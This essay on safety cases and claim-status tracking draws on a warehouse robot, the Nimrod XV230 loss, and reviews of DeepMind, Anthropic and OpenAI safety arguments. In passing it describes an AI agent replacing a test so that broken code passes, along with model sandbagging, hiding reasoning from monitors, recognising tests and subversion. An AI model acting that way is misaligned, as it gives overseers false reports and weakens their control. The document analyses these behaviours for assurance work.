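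| No finding read as no fault | The reviewers found no fault in the braking software. | The braking software has no faults. |
| An assumption cited until it looks like a result | We assume that the aisles stay dry during working hours. | The aisles stay dry during working hours, as the site report explains. |
| A summary that loses its qualifiers | At most 0.6% of encounters at the test site end in a collision, with at least 90% confidence, if the speed and braking premises hold. | The robot is more than 99% safe. |

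Sun and colleagues found a case in which a benchmark treated a small sample as if it represented every input. An AI agent had written a program for a standard matrix calculation. The benchmark's two correctness tests used the same random matrix for each size, and the program passed them and received full marks. Sun and colleagues' software tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's answer failed the check stated in the task.

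An absence of recorded harm is also easy to misread. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that it may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. For example, two years without a collision means little if the robot was rarely used. A firm should therefore report how much people used the robot and how they looked for problems.

An assumption can start to look like a result when documents cite one another. Suppose an engineer writes in the site report that the aisles are assumed to stay dry. A colleague cites the report in the braking calculation, and the head of safety then cites the calculation in the safety case. Readers of the safety case see a reference to a technical document, although nobody has checked the floor. Assumptions also weakened the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in flight in 2006.

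*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps a ledger of the claims in a research project, with a separate field for each claim's scope. One entry states that the system "lowers unsupported claim rate" compared with other ways of working. The scope field adds that the result comes from an automatic audit and is of borderline statistical significance. A summary that copied only the statement would lose these qualifiers and so upgrade the claim. Essential qualifiers should therefore be part of the claim's wording, even if this makes the sentence longer.

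### Computing the status

A firm can prevent some silent upgrades by having software work out each claim's status from the recorded evidence. Kumar and colleagues' software does this, and in their tests it rejected all 100 attempts to enter a status that contradicted the evidence. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) apply the idea to software written by AI agents. Their system stores claims, evidence and reviewers' verdicts, and calculates a claim's status whenever somebody needs it.

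The robot firm's spreadsheet could carry such changes upward too. If somebody marked the trial log as invalid, the detection claim would become *open*, and so would every conclusion that depends on it.

Xia and Wang add a gate, which is a list of evidence that must exist before a claim can enter a paper. The program can check whether a file exists, contains certain text or is unchanged. It cannot assess whether the evidence is good enough, so a poor test report could pass. Kumar and colleagues likewise leave people to judge whether an experiment supports a claim.

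Xia and Wang tested their system on 16 research tasks, each of which a language model attempted three times. The rate of unsupported claims fell by 8.43 percentage points compared with ordinary prompting, from about 13% to about 5%. The comparison between tasks gave a p-value of about 0.08, so chance remains a plausible explanation. To decide which claims were supported, a script looked for references to files, tables, metrics or calculations, so it could count a claim as supported even if the cited file did not justify it. An earlier experiment with 225 runs found that the gate had no effect on claim quality, and Xia and Wang kept this result in their ledger.

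### Separating the author from the approver

Whoever proposes a stronger status for a claim should not also approve it. In Tiwari and colleagues' system, nobody can give a verdict on their own claim. If a reviewer objects, whoever made the claim has to respond before the next verdict. After three objections, only a human can settle the matter.

Tiwari and colleagues tested their system with 12 scripted scenarios. It accepted the honest work in three and blocked the cheating or inadequate work in the other nine. In one scenario, an agent broke the code and replaced the test that would have exposed the mistake. The remaining tests passed, and a careless reviewer approved the work. The system still blocked it, because fewer tests had run than before and no human had approved the reduction.

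This suggests that simple checks can catch some mistakes that a reviewer misses. But the same team designed the cheats and the checks, so the result does not show how the system would handle a cheat the team had not thought of. Tiwari and colleagues also acknowledge that a reviewer may accept weak tests, and that two AI models from one company may miss the same mistakes.

### Expiry after changes

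A claim about one version of a system should not automatically carry over to the next. Tiwari and colleagues link each claim to a hash, a short code computed from the files for the relevant part of the program and everything it depends on. If any of these files changes, the hash changes too, and the claim expires until someone rechecks it.

An experiment compared this method with two simpler ones by making random changes to five public software projects. When four parts of a project changed, this method required new checks for between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims, depending on the project. Hashing the whole project would have required new checks for every claim, while hashing only the part named in the claim would have missed between 23% and 68% of the needed checks. But the method depends on a correct list of dependencies, and the software can miss some, such as code that a program loads only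 while it is running.

Many changes to a robot leave its files untouched. No hash changes when the cleaners buy a new floor polish or the staff get new jackets. The firm therefore also needs a list of physical changes and the claims that each one affects. This table covers a few of them:

| Change | What expires | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| New detector release | Detection limit and the 0.6% limit | Speed proof, stopping calculation and friction limit |
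| New floor polish | Friction limit and the 0.6% limit | Speed proof and stopping calculation; the detection limit too, if the polish causes no glare |
| Update to the speed software | Evidence that the software matches the control model, and the 0.6% limit | Speed proof for the old model, stopping calculation, detection limit and friction limit |
| Reflective jackets at the test site | Detection limit and the 0.6% limit | Speed proof, stopping calculation and friction limit |

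Expiry should also affect what the system may do. In the RobotCorp case, moving from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would suspend the coding agent's permission to add code to the product until the company revalidated the claim. A new detector release could automatically restrict the robot's driving to the hours when the gates are locked.

### A reason for every upgrade

Every upgrade should leave a record of what changed, who proposed and approved it, and what new evidence justified it. An entry for the new-site claim might read: "Changed from open to validated on 14 September 2026, after 2,995 independent encounters at the new site without a missed or late report. The head of testing proposed the change, and the head of safety approved it." A wording change that widens the claim's scope also needs an entry. Replacing "release 4 of the detector" with "the detector" is an upgrade, even though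 the label stays the same.

Kumar and colleagues' software records who made each change and why. Each entry also contains a code that depends on the previous entry, so if someone later edits an entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. Somebody with full access could recalculate all the codes, so the firm should keep a signed copy outside that person's control.

Lowering a claim's status should be easier than raising it. Anyone who sees a person slip on the warehouse floor should be able to reopen the friction claim without waiting for the head of safety to agree. If the report is mistaken, the firm loses some working time.

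### Links that nobody recorded

All these systems depend on people recording which claims rely on which evidence. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with artificial research projects, the software identified every affected claim when the list of links was complete. When they removed 5% of the links at random, 17.2% of the statements that should have been blocked after evidence changed were still usable. With 10% of the links missing, 24.2% were still usable. One missing link can do a lot of damage because the software may no longer have a record that a claim needs several pieces of evidence together.

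Extra false links also caused problems. When Kumar and colleagues added 10% more links, all of them false, 23.4% of the invalid statements remained usable, because a false link can look like an alternative argument. Recording the wrong kind of link causes problems too. The robot's stopping claim needs both timely detection and enough friction. If somebody records these as alternative arguments, the software will keep the claim in force after the friction evidence fails. When Kumar and colleagues made this mistake for every claim that needed several pieces of evidence, 57.1% of the invalid statements remained usable.

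They also tested the system on 13 real corrections to scientific software. Each time, it flagged the outdated statement and restored the claim once replacement evidence was available. But the developers had entered the links themselves, and nobody else used the system in the experiments. The percentages from the artificial projects may not apply to safety cases, whose arguments may be structured differently. None of these four systems was tested on a safety case for a physical machine.

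A firm could check its own links before relying on such software. It could pick ten premises at random and, for each one, ask an engineer who has not seen the links which conclusions would lose support if that premise were false. If the engineer names a conclusion that the software leaves unchanged, either the engineer is wrong or a link is missing.

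## What independent reviewers can do with claim status

An engineer who is new to a safety case can sometimes spot a missing link. Independent reviewers can do this for the whole case, starting from the decision it is meant to support. A claim-status table helps them choose where to look first, but they still have to examine the evidence because the people who built the system usually assign the labels.

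### A review of the warehouse robot

Suppose an outside reviewer has to advise whether the warehouse robot may work among staff. (All the findings in this example are invented.) The review has five steps:

1. **Fix the scope.** The reviewer asks which decision the case supports and writes it down, for example: "The robot with detector release 4 may drive among staff in ordinary work clothes at the test site until the end of the year."
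2. **Pick the claims that the decision depends on.** For each row of the table, the reviewer asks whether the decision would change if the claim were false. The new-site claim drops out, because this decision concerns only the test site.
3. **Check each status against its evidence.** The reviewer chooses a label from the evidence before looking at the firm's label, which might otherwise influence the choice.
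4. **Look for missing claims.** The reviewer asks how somebody could get hurt even if every claim in the table were true.
5. **Report which conclusions survive.** The report also lists anything the reviewer could not check.

What to check in the third step depends on the label:

| Label | What the reviewer checks | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The theorem's exact wording, its hypotheses and its axioms | A definition already contains the conclusion |
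| Conditional | The latest check of each premise | The cleaner has never heard of the friction limit |
| Validated | The raw records and the calculation of the limit | The firm counted repeats of a scene as new scenes |
| Open | Whether the firm is really withholding the use | The robot already drives there on busy days |

Checking a sample of the records is often enough to reveal careless work. If the firm had scored 5% of its 3,000 trial videos wrongly, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the mistakes. But the detection claim is that there were no misses in 3,000 trials, and a sample of 300 videos has only a 10% chance of including one particular bad trial. The reviewer should therefore watch all 3,000 videos, which takes about 17 hours at 20 seconds each.

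Suppose one video shows that the detector reported a person only 0.6 metres ahead. The upper limit on missed or late reports then rises to about 0.16%, above the firm's 0.1% threshold, so the claim that the detector reports people in time is *open*.

In the fourth step, the reviewer sees the robot's boxes slide forward during an emergency stop. No row in the table covers falling loads. The harder the robot brakes to protect a person, the more likely its boxes are to fall on that person, so the firm needs a new claim, which starts as *open*.

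The robot may still work at night behind locked gates, because that conclusion doesn't depend on the detector or the load. The conclusion that it may work among staff at the test site no longer holds. The firm now knows that to restore it, it would need more detection trials and evidence that the load stays in place.

### The open hazards of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. He led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in October 2009.

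BAE Systems, an aerospace company, had already drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The Review criticised BAE for leaving 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two figures cannot be added because the groups overlapped. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe's duct, was in both.

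The label on H73 was therefore accurate. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

The Review also criticised the ministry and QinetiQ, which received the work, because they "did not ask some intelligent questions" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*). They could have asked how many hazards were still open and which of those could destroy the aircraft. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE, but its independence was of little use without such questions.

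An accurate label has no effect if nobody has to act on it. Suppose a senior officer had been required to either restrict flying or accept the risk in their own name for every open hazard that could destroy the aircraft. The aircraft could not then have kept flying normally just because BAE stayed silent at a meeting. Nobody can be sure this would have saved XV230, but the Review considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

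The day after the Review came out, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009). According to slides by the UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2014), the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. The MAA, which regulates military aviation, dates from April 2010.

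### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published the safety case that RobotCorp's team tried to reuse. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth or the situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

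The reviewers had trouble with the first step, fixing the scope:

| Question | What the reviewers could establish |
|---|---|
| Which decision did the case support? | Perhaps the release of Gemini 2.5, or perhaps none, if the case was only research |
| What is severe harm? | DeepMind set no threshold, so the reviewers chose their own, such as losses above $1 billion |
| What is the system? | Either the model alone or the model with its tools and memory |
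| What is "internal deployment"? | Use within DeepMind or within all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| How long does the case hold? | About four months for the model's immediate successors, with no measurable limit |

The top claim was also worded more broadly than the text around it. In the diagram, the claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm", but the text mostly discussed harm from scheming, and the abstract used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". A reader who saw only the diagram might think the case also covered people misusing the model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad claim on purpose, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

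One premise behind this assumption was that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described the evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. They chose two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

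The CrowdStrike case is good evidence against the premise. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both cases show that normal controls can miss a very damaging change, but because they were accidents, they don't show how much stealth someone would need to cause such damage deliberately.

The reviewers then considered how strongly DeepMind's tests supported its claims. They described the strength of support in words instead of numbers, because any probabilities would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped.

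| Ability | Claim about the tests | Claim about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate support that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Weak support that it lacks this ability in deployment |
| Situational awareness | Moderate support that the model does not reliably show the behaviours the tests measured | Weak support that it lacks basic situational awareness in deployment |

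DeepMind's argument needs only one of the two deployment claims. Both have weak support, so the conclusion is *open* whichever one DeepMind relies on. The two claims about the tests could be *validated* if DeepMind stated their scope and a threshold.

DeepMind had listed some possible defeaters but still expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed it regarded the defeaters as acceptable residual doubts. But DeepMind had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so the defeaters remained unresolved.

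The reviewers developed their objections into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment. The first was about the tests, including the possibility that a model was sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose. The second was about oversight, since AI can produce more work than people can check. The third was that testing a product is not enough without evidence about how the company works.

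The reviewers applied the standards for a high-risk deployment decision, although they did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. If the case was only research, it would not have needed all the documents they found missing. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and thought the gaps reflected the state of the field.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

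METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low for the company's models as of summer 2025. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

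For each major claim, METR separately rated the reasoning, the information provided and its own agreement, so it could agree with a claim while finding the argument for it weak. The table compares METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with the later of the two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
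|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claims METR agreed with | 14 | 10 |
| Claims METR mostly agreed with | 2 | 4 |
| Claims METR was uncertain about | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic's overall conclusion | METR agreed | METR agreed |

The two reports made different claims, so these counts alone do not show that the second was weaker.

METR's access mattered in the first review because it let METR ask a question that someone with only the published report could hardly have asked. Anthropic had told METR that it put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

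An earlier version of this review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it completed only one interview before publishing.

In March 2026, METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised that the tests were artificial, and METR knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the tests had missed. This made METR less certain of the claims that depended on the tests. Anthropic had considered eight routes from sabotage to catastrophe, and for three of them METR mostly, but not fully, agreed that the risk was low.

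METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. Under the weakest-claim rule, this is reasonable only if the conclusion has enough support without the doubtful claim. METR gave some weight to Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. But a few weeks is a short time to notice sabotage that is rare or takes months to do damage.

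In the same review, METR found that a summary had left out a qualifier. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR learned from another Anthropic document that three of them had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell whether they had felt pressure to change them.

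METR reviewed the report it received in February, then reviewed it again after Anthropic revised it in response. The revision removed two significant and six minor issues. METR recommends the February review because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Outsiders can compare the two reviews to see which objections led to changes. METR again produced two versions of its review in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research.

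Anthropic could veto publication of the March review. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training, and reported that this did not affect its main conclusions. But a veto makes favourable reviews less convincing in general, because readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared. METR wants to limit Anthropic's control to removing confidential information.

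### Scores for procedures and their use

METR's ratings mainly cover evidence and reasoning. For automated driving, *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle et al., 2026) proposes scores that also cover how a company works. Each claim gets one score for procedural support, meaning the company has specified a suitable process, and another for implementation support, meaning it can show it followed that process. The status of the evidence is assessed separately.

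In the warehouse, a written instruction to test friction after each cleaning would give the friction claim procedural support, and a log of the test results would give it implementation support. The firm might have a good instruction that nobody follows, or a cleaner who tests the floor without any instruction, in which case the testing may stop if the cleaner leaves. The four labels do not distinguish between these situations, so a firm could add both scores to its table.

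Schnelle et al. intend the scores mainly to help a company decide what to improve, and regard them as a starting point for judging whether a whole case is credible. An outside reviewer would have to check the scores, just as they would the labels.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A company can also need a safety case before it has a product to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

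The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI asks developers to do:

- Check training data by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests.
- Track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which training has to stop.
- Attack their own sandboxes to find gaps.
- Keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can edit later.
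- Monitor agents live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically.

Most of these are measures rather than claims. As in ICO's example of adversarial training, a record that a company attacked its sandbox shows only that the attack took place. The company would still need a claim, such as "this model cannot reach the internet from this sandbox", and a reason to think that the attacks would have found a way out if one existed. The uneditable records would help reviewers most, because reviewers could check the company's summary against what the agents did.

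The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, so the assessments are not legally required audits.

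Apollo's task is the closest to a review of claim status. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI assessing claims about subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims, which in simpler words are:

- OpenAI's training gave the models no reason to learn subversion.
- Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
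- No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using the models.
- If a model planned subversion, its reasoning would give it away.

The claim about internal use depends partly on the claim about detection. If a model can hide its reasoning, a search of the records might find no attempts even though there were some. Apollo should therefore settle the detection claim before it gives much weight to a clean record.

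Apollo plans to publish its methods, its conclusions and a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

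### What a status table speeds up

A good table could have saved the DeepMind reviewers some of their four person-months. They spent time working out what the system was, where the company would use it and how much harm counted as severe. A completed scope field would have given them much of this information, and a "missing support" field could have shown them the weakest claims on the first day. They noted that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

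But a table would not have led the reviewers to the CrowdStrike update, because they had to look outside the safety case to find it. They would still have had to judge whether the tests measured the right abilities. A reviewer who works only from the rows can miss a hazard that nobody listed, like the sliding boxes on the warehouse robot.

The DeepMind review also gives some evidence about how people find flaws. Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts. These lists contained many of the problems the team later developed in detail, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted problems more readily. The team returned to the lists at the end and found several significant points that the structured work had not developed, including that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

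Experience and independent reading may therefore matter at least as much as a structured method. But this is the team's own account, and there was no comparison group. Robin Bloomfield, one of its authors, also helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, so the team was not a neutral judge of the method.

Researchers could better test whether a status table helps reviewers by planting known flaws in a safety case and giving it to two groups, only one of which has the table. They could then compare how many flaws each group finds and how long it takes. The DeepMind and METR reviews cannot show whether a table helps, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed.

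### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. The Nimrod Review described a similar attitude among the people involved, many of whom assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

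A status table could make this worse. It has an evidence field, where the owner of the detection claim can list 3,000 successful trials, but no field for the best reason to doubt that evidence. The firm could add such a field and have someone other than the owner fill it in.

Leveson's remedy is to try to show that the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues followed this advice, and their counter-cases were one result. They also recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, and work alone before any group discussion.

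Defenders of safety cases can reply that the format does not cause the bias, since an engineer who writes a test plan may also hope that the system passes. A written argument at least gives critics specific premises to attack, as DeepMind's did. This reply is fair when somebody capable attacks those premises, but much weaker when only the authors and their managers read the argument.

Reviewers who look for faults can be biased too. They may count a weak counterexample as a strong one or demand evidence that nobody could provide. The developer should have a chance to answer, and the reviewers should publish the answer with their objection.

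### The objection from paperwork

Safety cases can also become paperwork that people complete to satisfy a rule. The Nimrod Review called this "paper safety". According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the review proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" and set out six principles for writing them: they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The government rejected the new name.

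The same objection applies to a status table. An engineer rushing to complete a hundred rows may copy last year's entries and change the dates. The Nimrod's list of hazards had status labels, but the work behind it was seriously defective.

One reply is to keep the table for each decision short by leaving out claims that would not change the decision, whether true or false. The people who run the system should also write the entries, which is one way to follow the "home-grown" principle. A reviewer can then pick five rows at random and ask each row's owner to explain the evidence without notes. An owner who cannot do this has probably only filled in a form. Barrett and colleagues similarly want reviewers to look for evidence that people understand the risks, since having a safety case does not ensure that they do.

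Another reply is to give the labels consequences, so that an open claim automatically restricts what the robot may do. This gives people a reason to read the table, but it also tempts whoever fills it in to avoid the word "open". To keep the robot working, the head of testing might, for instance, call a claim *validated* after 50 trials. The firm can reduce this temptation by having someone outside the project assign the labels and by giving reviewers every earlier version of the table.
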